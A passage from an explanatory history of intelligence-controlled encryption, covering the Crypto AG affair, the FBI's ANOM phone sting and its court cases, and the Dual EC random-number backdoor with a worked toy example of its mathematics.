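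Four years later, President Ronald Reagan gave customers a warning. After the bombing of La Belle, a West Berlin discotheque, in April 1986, he went on television to explain why he had ordered air strikes on Libya. He described messages between Tripoli and the Libyan mission in East Berlin in enough detail for any listener to work out that the United States had decoded them. Dobson and colleagues list the bombing among the events on which Crypto AG machines provided intelligence. Libya at some point bought machines from Gretag, the Swiss maker outside the agencies' control, so it may be one of the few customers that Crypto AG lost. Iran questioned the salesman Hans Bühler about the machines after the Berlin bombing but remained a loyal customer.

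In March 1992 Iran arrested Bühler on a sales trip to Tehran. The Warwick historians link the arrest to Iranian suspicions about the machines. However, Crypto Museum's *Hans Bühler* notes that the charges were spying, bribery, illegal contacts and alcohol, with no mention of rigged equipment. The CIA later concluded that Iran had probably wanted someone to trade for an Iranian whom the Swiss had arrested over the murder of Shapour Bakhtiar. This explanation fits Iran's behaviour as a customer better, although the CIA had an interest in believing that its secret was safe.

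Interrogators questioned Bühler three times a day for nine months, but he did not know about the operation and had no secret to give them. The CIA agreed to pay half of his $1 million bail, but the White House refused, so the BND paid all of it. Bühler came home in January 1993 convinced that the company had not done enough for him, and he began telling journalists that its machines had backdoors. Crypto AG fired him on 10 March, sixteen years to the day after it had fired Frutiger, both times against the agencies' wishes. A week later he called a telephone number that a journalist had slipped into his pocket at Zürich airport and reached Frutiger.

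The company paid Bühler 250,000 Swiss francs that December, under an agreement that did not stop him from talking to the press. In March 1994 he said on Swiss and Austrian television that the BND was behind the company. He was right, but he had no documents. Frutiger appeared on the same programme in silhouette with a disguised voice, and later denied to the police that it was him. A book about the affair by the journalist Res Strehle came out at the same time, but lost credibility by suggesting that the car crash that killed Hagelin's son was suspicious. Michael Grupe, Wagner's successor, told the interviewer that the German and Swiss governments were customers and would never buy rigged machines. Both were customers, but the agencies' rules entitled them to secure versions.

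Crypto Museum also describes how a lawsuit nearly ended the operation. The CIA worried that suing Bühler could expose its role, but thought that customers would see a settlement as an admission. In August 1994 it decided to let the company sue and to drag out the case until he ran out of money. In July 1995 the court ruled that both sides had to prove their claims, so Crypto AG would have to show that Western intelligence had never manipulated its machines. Bühler then broke a court order by giving an interview to Scott Shane of the *Baltimore Sun*, which weakened his position. He settled, declared his accusations groundless, and accepted a penalty of 100,000 francs for every further conversation with the press.

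The *Baltimore Sun* article of 10 December 1995 had the best evidence so far. Shane had the minutes of the 1975 Motorola meeting, which named Nora Mackebee, an NSA cryptographer. Grupe called the allegations "pure invention" by disgruntled employees. This time the company did lose business. The *Washington Post*'s 2020 investigation reported that at least half a dozen countries, including Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia, cancelled or suspended contracts amid the publicity of those years. Iran resumed buying almost at once.

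*Der Spiegel* followed in 1996 with a report in which a former employee, probably Frutiger, confirmed Mackebee's visits. Around 2000, Wayne Madsen's article and a wider debate about American eavesdropping revived the story, and the next chief executive, Armin Huber, formally denied it. He argued that no third party could be involved because a Liechtenstein holding company owned Crypto AG, but that company concealed the CIA's involvement.

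### What the Swiss knew

Switzerland was the country best placed to expose the company. In autumn 1993 its foreign intelligence service learned that American and German intelligence owned Crypto AG and that the firm exported weak machines alongside strong ones. According to GPDel, the service decided to exploit the weakness and collected technical details of the ciphers and lists of customers, at first on its own and later with American consent. At any one time only the head of the service and one or two others knew, and their military superiors did not. In a note written in March 1994, the service withheld the owners' identity from the defence minister, Kaspar Villiger. The press reports worried Villiger enough that he asked the army's specialists whether the army's own cipher machines were safe.

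Meanwhile the federal police were investigating Bühler's claims. In 1994 they questioned him and 20 other people, including current and former Crypto AG staff and board members. Only two could describe any alleged manipulation first-hand, and the rest had heard rumours. The police also had indications that the company might be selling two grades of encryption. The foreign intelligence service misled the police, and their final report, in May 1995, said they had been unable to identify the company's real owners.

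In May 1994, the justice ministry also pressed Georg Stucky, a member of parliament who sat on Crypto AG's board, to help establish who owned the company, without success. The CIA history and other files indicate that the company's managers had told him the truth about its ownership that spring, but he told GPDel in 2020 that he had not known he was working for a company owned by American intelligence. Two years after the investigation ended, the police sent Crypto AG, at its request, a letter summarising their inconclusive results, which would have been useful for reassuring nervous customers.

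Accounts differ on whether anyone rigged the police investigation. According to the CIA, a Swiss military intelligence official promised that any official inquiry would find no manipulation, and that four of the five mathematicians who might examine the machines could be relied on. GPDel found no sign that politicians had obstructed the police, and judged that the police had used every means open to them. Both accounts can be true, since the intelligence service could defeat the investigation just by withholding what it knew, and GPDel criticises it for doing so.

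The secret then stayed inside the service for another quarter of a century. In 2017 its director, Markus Seiler, refused to accept a written note about it. His successor, Jean-Philippe Gaudin, ordered a review in June 2019, shortly before he learned that journalists were investigating. On 19 August he told the defence minister, Viola Amherd. GPDel found no evidence that anyone had informed her predecessors. In its May 2021 reply to GPDel, the Swiss government blamed staff who had meant to keep the operation away from political control.

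### The leak of 2020

Former employees had been making the central accusation against Crypto AG since 1977, and leaked histories from its owners, the CIA and BND, finally confirmed it. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) reported that the German broadcaster ZDF, the Washington Post and Swiss television had worked on the story together.

By then the old Crypto AG no longer existed, and the consequences fell on Crypto International, the firm that had bought its foreign business. In July 2020 it announced that it would dismiss 83 of its 85 staff. The Swiss government had also stopped deciding on its export applications, so it is hard to tell how far the dismissals reflected a loss of trust among customers. In the same reply to GPDel, the Swiss government noted that hardly any foreign governments had reacted towards Switzerland. Swiss prosecutors, who had ordered the seizure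 of almost 400 devices, closed their case. They accepted that the exported machines had contained weaknesses, but found that the Swiss service's cooperation with foreign intelligence had a legal basis from 2002 onward.

### Why so many customers stayed

The historian Jason Dymydiuk attributes the operation's survival after so many disclosures to a combination of geopolitical influences on the target countries, the customers' limited resources, and brilliant individuals working for the CIA and BND inside the company.

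Individuals mattered most in the early 1980s. Argentina probably would not have remained a customer in 1982 without Widman. But he retired in January 1995, before the *Baltimore Sun* article, and the CIA kept the company going for another 23 years. Insiders also did much of the damage. Wagner fired Frutiger and Grupe fired Bühler, and Frutiger and Bühler then became the press's two main witnesses.

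Lack of skill does not fully explain why customers stayed with Crypto AG, because Yugoslavia, Italy, Egypt and the Argentine navy all found real flaws. Finding a flaw takes only one successful attack, but they could not confirm that a repair had worked, because that meant ruling out every attack, including any that only the NSA knew. Switzerland was better able than most to check its machines. GPDel concluded that Crypto AG never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could inspect the designs and even influence them because the maker was local. Even so, another Swiss firm sold insecure equipment to the federal government. Swiss television identified the firm as Omnisec, and *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) adds that the buyers included the Swiss intelligence services.

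Geopolitics influenced the dealings with Chile and Argentina. American control over export licences blocked Chile's alternative, while Argentina cared about reading its neighbours' messages as well as protecting its own. The agencies' hold over other manufacturers also limited customers' alternatives. Domestic production was a more reliable option. Saddam Hussein insisted on cipher equipment made in Iraq, and Crypto AG largely lost its market there.

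## How did the FBI run an encrypted phone network for criminals?

From 2018 to 2021 the FBI secretly controlled ANOM, an encrypted messaging service that criminals bought because they believed the police could not read their messages. ANOM had little in common with Crypto AG beyond secret control of the maker. It lasted less than three years, spread through criminal networks, relied on court orders and ended when its operators revealed the FBI's control.

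### An unfinished phone

In 2017 the FBI's San Diego office began investigating Phantom Secure, a Canadian company that sold encrypted phones to drug traffickers. Six months' service cost $1,500 to $2,000. The phones could message only each other and could not make ordinary calls or browse the web. Police arrested the chief executive, Vincent Ramos, in March 2018, which shut the company down and left its customers looking for a new supplier.

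According to a sworn statement by FBI agent Nicholas Cheviron in *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021), agents then recruited a developer who had sold phones for Phantom Secure and its rival Sky Global, and who had put a lot of money into a new device named Anom. The developer had been convicted of importing drugs, faced further charges and hoped for a lighter sentence. The developer gave the FBI the device and an introduction to the developer's distributors. The FBI paid the developer $120,000, plus nearly $60,000 for living and travel expenses.

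The product was unfinished, so the FBI could put in a backdoor before there were any customers. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of California emphasised this in its announcement, *FBI's Encrypted Phone Platform Infiltrated Hundreds of Criminal Syndicates*. In earlier cases, the police had targeted services that criminals were already using.

### How the hidden copy worked

The FBI, the Australian Federal Police (AFP) and the developer built what Cheviron calls a master key into the app's encryption. When a user pressed "send", this happened:

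1. The app encrypted the message and sent it to the recipient as usual.
2. It also created a second message, containing a copy of the first and some extra data.
3. The second message travelled, encrypted, to an "iBot" server outside the United States.
4. That server decrypted the copy and immediately encrypted it again with the FBI's own code.
5. The copy then went to a second server, which belonged to the FBI, where investigators could decrypt and read it.

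Cheviron compares the hidden copy to the BCC line of an email, which sends a message to someone the other recipients can't see. The extra data included the phone's location. According to Criminal Legal News, users had heard that nobody could find their phones through GPS, but FBI documents described the coordinates as generally reliable.

ANOM's backdoor was much simpler than Crypto AG's weakened ciphers. The app sent investigators a copy of each message that they could decrypt with their own key, so the cipher itself could be sound.

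Users had little reason to suspect any of this, since their messages arrived normally and the phone had the features they expected of a secure device. The ERR News article *FBI controversial smartphone sting operation led to nearly 30 arrests in Estonia* describes a modified Google Pixel that displayed the usual apps. Users reached their messages by opening the calculator and typing a PIN. The phone could not make voice calls, which buyers took as protection against wiretaps. The distributor could remotely erase a phone that the police had seized, but the investigators already had the messages.

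### Sellers who did not know

Criminals would not have bought phones from a stranger, and distributors of such phones often checked buyers through personal ties or past criminal dealings to keep the police out. The FBI therefore started with sellers whom criminals already trusted. In October 2018 the developer offered ANOM to three former Phantom Secure distributors, mainly connected to Australian gangs, who agreed because they expected to make a lot of money. The vetting of buyers probably also kept the phones away from most of the security researchers who might have examined them.

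The distributors did not know that the FBI was behind ANOM. According to a Finnish journalist whom ERR News interviewed, ANOM's staff did not know either. One distributor, "Alex", a Finn living in Spain, sold hundreds of the phones and erased them on request. American prosecutors later charged him, and he accepted a plea deal that limited his sentence to three years. A grand jury in San Diego indicted 17 alleged distributors for racketeering, alleging that they and others had promoted ANOM as "designed by criminals for criminals".

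The first trial, with about fifty phones in Australia, gave the AFP access to two of the country's most sophisticated criminal networks. The phone network grew slowly until the summer of 2019, when demand from outside Australia picked up. *Inside the Biggest FBI Sting Operation in History*, by the journalist Joseph Cox, follows a drug kingpin, "Microsoft", whose attempt to seize control of the phone company helped the FBI, which secretly ran it.

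The police also removed ANOM's competitors. Demand for ANOM rose in July 2020, when European investigators announced that they had broken up EncroChat, another encrypted phone service. In March 2021 San Diego prosecutors, who were also working on the ANOM case, charged the head of Sky Global, and that company shut down too. ANOM grew from about 3,000 active users before the charges to close to 9,000 two months later.

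Some users kept trusting their phones even after arrests. In February 2021 Estonian police caught a gang's couriers collecting five kilograms of cocaine. Gert Raal, a trafficker who later went to prison, discussed the disappearance with an associate over ANOM. They considered erasing their phones but did not. Because they already suspected that the police were following the shipment, the arrests did not make them suspect the phones.

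Many police officers knew about the operation by then. German federal police had been able to read decrypted messages since September 2020, and the FBI approached Estonia in January 2021. Telling so many people was risky because the messages showed that corrupt officials were passing police reports and warrants to criminals. Even so, the secret apparently never leaked to ANOM's customers.

### Why the server was in Lithuania

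The FBI did not read the messages on its network for the first year. The Australian court order let the Australian Federal Police (AFP) monitor phones that were in Australia or had a clear link to it, but did not allow the AFP to share the contents with foreign partners. The AFP could give the FBI only a general description of what people were discussing.

American law was the other obstacle. Cox reported in 404 Media's *Revealed* that the FBI might have needed a separate order for every phone user. The FBI turned instead to a country that court records did not name. That country would host an iBot server, get an order from its own courts to copy the contents, and send the copies to the United States under a legal assistance treaty. A judge there signed the order in October 2019, and the FBI received the first data on 21 October and new data every Monday, Wednesday and Friday after that.

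The FBI excluded phones in the United States, which it recognised by their mobile country code. This affected about 15 users. The AFP agreed to watch those phones for threats to life.

The third country asked for confidentiality, but a source briefed on the operation told Cox that it was Lithuania. The US Attorney's Office had listed the Lithuanian Criminal Police Bureau among its partners in June 2021 but did not mention a server.

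In September 2025 leaked documents cast doubt on the Lithuanian court order. *Vertrauen statt Rechtsstaat* (Althaus and Samek, 2025) summarises the findings of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a German newspaper that had seen the order and emails between the FBI and Lithuanian officials. The Lithuanian police had rented the server for the FBI. The judge in Vilnius authorised them to copy data from "a server", apparently unaware that they were the ones renting it. According to the newspaper, the officials had agreed to leave three facts out of the request: the FBI had developed the service, the server held decrypted messages, and the copying would be continuous surveillance rather than a single backup. A Lithuanian professor of criminal law told the newspaper that the judge would not have signed if she had known.

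LRT's *FBI-run encrypted phone data was stored on server in Lithuania* (2025) places the server in Šiauliai. It cites a Lithuanian news site's report that the FBI's first draft disclosed its control of the server and that Lithuanian officials suggested removing this disclosure. The FBI maintains that the operation was lawful. Lithuanian prosecutors declined to comment on their country's role, citing confidentiality. If the leaked documents are genuine, a court approved the surveillance without knowing what it was approving. No court is known to have approved the surveillance conducted through Crypto AG.

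### How many phones, messages and arrests?

Cheviron swore his statement in May 2021, and the US Attorney's Office published its figures three weeks later, after the raids.

| | Cheviron, May 2021 | U.S. Attorney's Office, June 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Devices | 11,800, about 9,000 of them active | More than 12,000 |
| Messages | More than 20 million | More than 27 million |
| Countries | More than 90 | More than 100 |
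| Criminal groups | More than 300 | More than 300 |
| Arrests | Not given | 800 |

Europol, the European Union's police agency, gave the same number of arrests in *800 criminals arrested in biggest ever law enforcement operation against encrypted communication* (2021). NPR Illinois (2021) quotes Europol's figures of 27 million messages and over 100 countries. These are not independent checks, because the agencies worked together and the messages came from the same system.

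The biggest difference is in the number of messages. If both counts were exact, each active phone would have sent about 37 messages a day in the three weeks between the counts. This is possible, but Cheviron may have used an older round number. The AFP counted about 28 million messages, over a period that began a year before the FBI had access.

Australian figures also vary. Balani's *AN0M in the High Court* (2026) reports 921 phones distributed in the country, while iTnews' *High Court upholds retrospective legal fix for AN0M surveillance sting* reports 1,650 users. Phones that arrived from abroad or changed hands could explain the difference.

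Every copy of ANOM was compromised. The FBI also collected the messages of nearly all its users, which makes ANOM unusual. A country that bought a rigged Crypto AG machine, by contrast, might never have had its messages read.

It is less clear whether all the users were criminals. Cheviron believed they were, partly because such an expensive phone with so few functions would not appeal to anyone else. Alex told ERR News that his customers included lawyers, politicians and people cheating on their wives. Ago Leis, an Estonian police officer who worked on the case, replied that his team had found no lovers in the messages. The European Criminal Bar Association (ECBA) and Fair Trials, a legal campaign group, point out in *Gert Raal & Margus Reudolph v. Estonia* (2026) that 800 arrests among 11,800 users leave 11,000 people unaccounted for. Some of them may have been criminals whom the police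 could not identify or find, so the number of arrests does not show how many users were criminals.

### A warning and a planned ending

In March 2021 an anonymous blogger who had tested an ANOM phone called the service a scam, reporting that the phone contacted a worrying number of internet addresses in the United States, Australia and other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The hidden copy of each message had to leave the phone, so someone watching the traffic could notice it without being able to read it. Most Crypto AG machines sent no extra traffic, because the agencies intercepted the ordinary message.

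The post had no obvious effect on sales. It appeared just as Sky Global's former customers were looking for new phones, and ANOM's active users roughly tripled between mid-March and mid-May. The post was also weak evidence because it was anonymous and sellers in this business had good reason to disparage each other's products.

The operation ended on 7 June 2021, the day the Lithuanian court order expired. Over two days, more than 9,000 officers searched more than 700 places and arrested more than 500 people. The US Attorney's Office then published an account of how the backdoor worked.

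Prosecutors needed the messages as evidence, so the FBI could not have kept ANOM secret forever. The FBI also saw publicity as a benefit. Cheviron had written in May that one goal was to shake confidence in the whole encrypted phone industry. Jamie Arnold, an FBI official in San Diego, hoped that criminals everywhere would now fear that the police were running their phone service. Crypto AG's owners, by contrast, needed customers to keep trusting its machines.

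### What the courts decided

Courts have mostly admitted ANOM messages as evidence, although they disagree about whether the FBI obtained them lawfully.

In Australia, the dispute was over when the app copied messages. Australian law restricts intercepting a message while it is "passing over a telecommunications system". The AFP had obtained its warrants under other laws, on surveillance devices and on crimes in general. Two defendants, known in court as CD and TB, argued that the app had intercepted their messages illegally. A trial judge in South Australia and then the state's Court of Appeal rejected this argument, and in November 2024 the High Court agreed to hear a further appeal.

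Two weeks later the government introduced a bill to settle the matter. The resulting Act declared that information obtained under the ANOM warrants was lawfully obtained and had not been intercepted in transit. The defendants argued that Parliament was doing the courts' job. In *CD & Anor v The Commonwealth of Australia* (2025), the High Court of Australia unanimously upheld the Act and dropped the original appeal as moot, so it never decided whether ANOM had intercepted messages illegally. The judges reasoned that the Act changed a rule of evidence and left questions of guilt to the courts. Balani objects that admitting such incriminating messages could decide the verdict.

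In Finland, by contrast, an early district court ruling reported by VICE excluded the messages because the authorities had not obtained the permits they needed. In *KKO:2023:14* (2023), the Supreme Court of Finland agreed that the FBI had unlawfully obtained messages between people in Finland, but admitted them anyway. Finnish law allows such evidence if the trial stays fair, and the defendants had lawyers and could see the same material as the prosecutor.

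The defendants also argued that the FBI had helped commit the crimes by providing the phones. The Finnish court accepted that ANOM might have made crimes easier to plan, but compared it to any other messaging service. The FBI had not put the defendants in touch with each other or tried to buy drugs from them, and nothing indicated that it had incited them.

German courts were divided at first. In *Strafprozessuale Verwertbarkeit von ANOM-Chats* (2023), Munich's higher regional court (OLG München) refused to use the messages because it could not check how the FBI had obtained them. Germany's highest criminal court, the BGH, allowed them in *ANOM-Chatdaten zur Aufklärung schwerer Straftaten verwertbar* (2025), the case of a drug dealer sentenced to seven and a half years. According to *What Remains of the ordre public in Transnational Surveillance?* (Wahl, 2026), the BGH presumed that foreign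 authorities had acted lawfully unless reliable evidence showed otherwise. It called the operation a permissible investigative trick and did not consider it indiscriminate mass surveillance.

On 23 September 2025, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to take up a complaint about the use of ANOM chat data as evidence (*Keine verfassungsrechtlichen Bedenken gegen die Verwertbarkeit von ANOM-Chatdaten als Beweismittel*). The court saw no facts that would undermine trust in the unnamed country. Six days later, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* published its findings about the Vilnius court.

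Wahl considers the presumption circular, because defendants cannot produce evidence about a procedure that the FBI keeps secret. He also rejects the idea that buying the phone was grounds for suspicion, arguing that the same logic would make anyone with a numbered bank account in the Cayman Islands a suspect. In January 2024, Switzerland's highest court similarly found no plausible explanation of how American investigators could already have had concrete suspicions against some 12,000 buyers.

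In the United States, defence lawyers demanded the name of the third country so that they could challenge the surveillance. One of them, Patrick Griffin, accused the government of using a European country to get around American privacy law. The same San Diego prosecutors announced in *All Extradited Distributors of ANOM Hardened Encrypted Devices Plead Guilty to Racketeering Conspiracy* that all eight distributors extradited to the United States by then had pleaded guilty. None of the eight therefore had a trial that could test how the FBI had collected the messages.

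Estonia's Supreme Court also admitted the evidence in early 2025, and Raal and another defendant took their case to the European Court of Human Rights. In their 2026 submission to that court, ECBA and Fair Trials argue that the defence should have access to the raw data and be told how the authorities collected it. They also think the rules on entrapment are relevant when a state creates and promotes a tool it intends criminals to use. Vahur Verte, the Estonian prosecutor who handled most of the country's ANOM cases, says his American colleagues have repeatedly confirmed that the operation was legal. He thinks police should be able to cooperate across borders as criminals do.

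## How could a public random-number standard contain a backdoor?

Independent firms built Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC) into their own software from a standard that NIST published in 2006, whereas the CIA, the BND and the FBI secretly controlled the companies that sold their rigged products. The mathematics shows that whoever chose Dual EC's two constants could have kept a key to its output. The claim that the NSA did so is a strong inference, but the mathematics alone does not prove it.

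### Why encryption needs unpredictable numbers

Software picks encryption keys at random so that nobody can guess them. It also makes each connection different by sending random numbers called nonces, which are not encrypted. Keys and nonces often come from the same generator, so an eavesdropper can see part of its output and try to work out the rest.

Computers cannot collect much true randomness. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015), the main history of the affair, describes how software gathers a little from unpredictable physical events in the machine and stretches it into as many numbers as it needs.

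A pseudorandom number generator does the stretching. It keeps a secret number, its *internal state*. When the software requests a random number, the generator uses the state to calculate both an output and a new state, which replaces the old one. The rules for both calculations are public and involve no randomness, so anyone who learns the state once can calculate every later output. A secure generator must therefore make it infeasible to calculate the state from its output. A simple shift register, like the four-cell example in the account of Crypto AG's machines, fails this test.

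### Two points on a curve

Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, which is a set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. The arithmetic is modulo a large prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. A fixed rule for adding two points on the curve gives a third, and *s*P means the sum of *s* copies of the point P. A computer can calculate *s*P quickly even if *s* has more than 70 digits. Recovering *s* from P and *s*P is so hard that widely used signature and encryption systems rely on that difficulty.

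The standard specifies two points, P and Q. In the basic version, the state *s* is a 256-bit number, and the generator uses it twice:

- next state = x(*s*P)
- output = x(*s*Q), without its first 16 bits

Here x( ) means the x-coordinate of the point in brackets. An x-coordinate takes up 32 bytes, so each output is 30 bytes long.

Both calculations are hard to reverse, but they start from the same *s*. The number of points on the curve is prime, which guarantees that some number *d* exists for which P = *d*Q. Someone who knows *d* can take the point behind an output and multiply it:

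*d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P

The x-coordinate of *s*P is the next state. The insider gets from an output to the next state without ever learning *s*.

The 16 missing bits barely slow this down. Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014), in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, set out the steps:

1. Take one 30-byte output and list all 2^16, or 65,536, ways to fill in the missing bits.
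2. For each one, use the curve's equation to find a matching y-coordinate. About half have none, which leaves roughly 32,000 possible points. The others have two, but both lead to the same answer.
3. Multiply each possible point by *d* and take the x-coordinate. This gives a list of possible next states.
4. Calculate the output that each of these states would produce, and keep the one that matches the generator's actual next output.

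The designer of the constants can easily get *d* by choosing it first and then calculating P as *d*Q. Outsiders who have only P and Q would have to work backward to *d*, which is hard. Dual EC's backdoor is therefore more exclusive than Crypto AG's weakened ciphers, because an eavesdropper who fully understands it still cannot use it without *d*.

### The same trick with small numbers

Powers modulo 23 behave enough like points on a curve to show how this works. Let *h* = 5 stand for Q, and let the secret *d* be 3. Then *g*, which stands for P, is 5³ = 125, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 23. From a state *s*, the generator outputs 5^*s* and moves to the state 10^*s*, both modulo 23. This toy version does not drop any bits.

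Suppose the state is 7. The output is 5^7 = 78,125, which leaves 17. An insider who sees 17 calculates 17³ = 4,913, which leaves 14. That is also the generator's next state, because 10^7 leaves 14. The insider can now calculate 5^14, which leaves 13, and so knows the next output before it appears. The same method keeps working:

| Secret state | Public output | Insider's calculation of the next state |
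| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 17 | 17³ leaves 14 |
| 14 | 13 | 13³ leaves 12 |
| 12 | 18 | 18³ leaves 13 |

It works because (5^*s*)³ equals (5³)^*s*, which is 10^*s*. An outsider could find the state in this example by trying all 22 possible exponents, but with 256-bit numbers there are far too many to try.

### How an NSA design became a standard

Work on the standard began around 1998 in a committee that writes banking standards under the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). The NIST cryptographer John Kelsey, in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, recalls that the work made very little progress at first and eventually became mainly a NIST and NSA project. Outsiders had to pay for ANSI's documents, so NIST decided to publish its own nearly identical text for free.

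NIST's text listed Kelsey and his colleague Elaine Barker as its authors but did not tell readers who had designed Dual EC. In an internal draft, Kelsey had asked for someone with more mathematical background, perhaps from the NSA, to check what he had written about the generator. Years later, his *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (2015) stated that the NSA had provided the generator. Project Bullrun's *Where does Dual EC come from?* (2014), part of a website that Bernstein and colleagues run, also quotes him as saying that P and Q came from the NSA's designers.

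The generator entered an international standard before it entered the American one. By the summer of 2003 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had a draft on random numbers without Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 voting countries approved the draft. The United States objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement, which contained Dual EC with the same P and Q. ISO published a standard with Dual EC in 2005.

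On 27 October 2004 Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop that July, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was essentially the public key for some random private key. This means someone had picked a secret number and multiplied P by it, and anyone who knows that number can easily calculate *d*. Johnson added that there was another way to generate Q, but the NSA had "kyboshed" it and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey said in 2014 that he had not understood at the time why this mattered.

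Choosing the points P and Q openly would have removed the suspicion. A designer can put arbitrary text through a hash function, which scrambles its input irreversibly, and use the result as the x-coordinate of Q. If the designer chooses P in a similarly open way, nobody knows *d*, and anyone can repeat the calculation to check.

Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom described the backdoor in a patent application in January 2005, but apparently did not tell the ANSI committee. According to Kelsey, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported it to ANSI that year. The NSA responded that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". It wanted government certification for existing devices that used those points, and said it would be reasonable to let other users generate their own.

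NIST then added an appendix explaining how to generate different values of P and Q, but it advised against using them. The certification rules required the standard P and Q, so a company that replaced them could not get its Dual EC software certified. NIST could have generated a new Q and kept the NSA's version as an option for NSA devices.

Dual EC was also slow and biased. Bernstein and colleagues call it thousands of times slower than the alternatives, while Checkoway and colleagues estimate that it is about a hundred times slower even after every known improvement. In March 2006 the Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen showed that its output was noticeably biased, and two researchers in Eindhoven improved on his attack in May. The obvious repair was to output far fewer bits at a time, which would also have closed the backdoor because an insider would have had too many missing bits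 to guess. NIST published the standard in June 2006 without fixing the bias. It also approved three other generators, so users had a choice.

A month later, the World Intellectual Property Organization published Certicom's patent application online, which clearly explained the backdoor. Hardly anyone noticed it until December 2013. Brown later wrote that he had wanted to make the possibility public, "at first quietly", and had expected the publicity that followed to make NIST withdraw the default points. The US Department of Defense had reviewed the application and recommended against keeping it secret. This is weak evidence in the NSA's favour, because a secrecy order might have attracted attention and the reviewers may not have known what the agency's designers knew.

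### The warnings of 2007

In August 2007 Ferguson and his Microsoft colleague Dan Shumow presented the attack at a large cryptography conference in Santa Barbara. In *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, they objected that the standard did not state how Q was derived. They suggested changing the points and outputting fewer bits, and said explicitly that they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor. That November the security writer Bruce Schneier advised readers of *Wired* not to use Dual EC under any circumstances.

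NIST wrote to Schneier that it was keeping the generator because it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers or ever would. But outsiders could hardly have supplied such evidence without a leak.

NIST had changed the standard that March in a way that would help an insider. Dual EC lets software mix extra data, such as the time, into the state. In the 2006 version, the generator mixed this data into *s* after producing an output and before multiplying by P. An insider who had calculated *s*P from a short output therefore had the wrong point. The 2007 version multiplies by P first and then mixes in the data, so the insider gets the right state and only has to guess the extra data.

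The official purpose of the change was to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the generator's state. Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler and more efficient way to do this that would not have repaired the backdoor. Even so, the change is weak evidence of a plot, because none of the attacks Checkoway and colleagues carried out depended on it.

### The Snowden documents and the RSA contract

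By the end of 2007 academic cryptographers regarded Dual EC as dead. They learned otherwise in September 2013, when the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described a $250-million-a-year NSA programme to put weaknesses into commercial products and influence standards. The *Times* wrote that classified memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness found by the Microsoft researchers. It also reported that the NSA had privately called its effort to get the standard adopted internationally "a challenge in finesse".

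Dozens of commercial products on NIST's list of tested software included Dual EC, and Juniper used it in its firewalls. It was also the default generator in BSAFE, a toolkit that the security company RSA sold to other software makers. A programmer who left BSAFE's default settings alone would therefore be using Dual EC, perhaps without having heard of it.

In December 2013, the Reuters report *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* (Menn, 2013) cited two sources familiar with the contract who said RSA had received $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default. This was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned in the previous year. In the 1990s, RSA had led the industry's campaign against the Clipper chip, a government plan for phones and computers with built-in access for investigators. By 2005, according to the longer version of the Reuters report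 in Lincoln Daily News, tools such as BSAFE brought in less than 9% of RSA's revenue, and many of the leading engineers had left. Former employees said that business managers had handled the contract and that nobody had raised an alarm.

RSA adopted the Dual EC generator before NIST approved it. An official familiar with the process told Reuters that the NSA then cited the generator's early adoption inside the government to argue for approval.

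On 22 December, RSA categorically denied having a secret contract to build a "known flawed" generator into BSAFE (Forno, 2013, *RSA Response to Media Claims Regarding NSA Relationship*). It said it had chosen Dual EC as the default in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in strengthening encryption (Schneier on Security, 2013, *NSA Spying*). It also denied making any contract with the intention of weakening its products. iMore's *RSA refutes 'secret contract' deal with NSA* pointed out that this did not deny taking the money, and the digital rights group EFF called RSA's statement a non-denial.

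Both accounts could be largely true. Several former employees told Menn that government officials had misled RSA by presenting Dual EC as a secure advance. If so, the NSA paid for a default setting, and the people who accepted the money were unwitting. The report of the payment rests on two unnamed sources, and RSA has not confirmed it.

RSA kept the generator as its default after the attack became public in August 2007, so ignorance is a weaker excuse from then on. Art Coviello, RSA's chairman, said in 2014 that the setting had helped the company meet government certification requirements, since most of its remaining customers for encryption tools were federal agencies or their suppliers. But NIST had approved three other generators, so certification alone does not explain why RSA preferred the slowest one.

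### What an attack would cost

Checkoway and colleagues tested whether an insider could use the backdoor against real implementations of TLS, the protocol that protects "https" web pages. At the start of a TLS connection, the server sends some random numbers unencrypted and uses other outputs of the same generator to make secret keys. The researchers did not know the real *d*, so they replaced the points in four software libraries with points whose *d* they knew. They then recorded connections and tried to break them on a cluster of 16 processors.

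| Software | Was Dual EC the default? | Longest time to break a connection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BSAFE for C | Yes | About 2 seconds |
| BSAFE for Java | Yes | 64 minutes |
| Windows SChannel, using earlier connections | No | 63 minutes |
| Windows SChannel, using one connection | No | 183 minutes |
| OpenSSL, after a repair | No | From about 1 second to 83 minutes or far longer |

The differences in attack difficulty come from small programming decisions. The C version of BSAFE sent 60 consecutive random bytes unencrypted, which always included a complete 30-byte output. The Java version sent only 28, so the attacker had to try up to 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) completions. OpenSSL mixed in the time, a counter and a process number, so the difficulty depended on how much of this the attacker already knew.

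For implementations other than OpenSSL, the electricity for one attack typically cost between a thousandth of a cent and a dollar. The attacker usually only had to listen, and could break recorded connections long afterwards. With some types of signature, breaking a single connection also revealed the server's long-term signing key, which would let the attacker impersonate the server.

OpenSSL needed repair because a faulty self-test in its certified version shut Dual EC down as soon as it started. The fault did not appear in test mode, so the routine tests missed it. Probably few people, if any, ever used Dual EC with OpenSSL, although a company might have fixed the fault privately.

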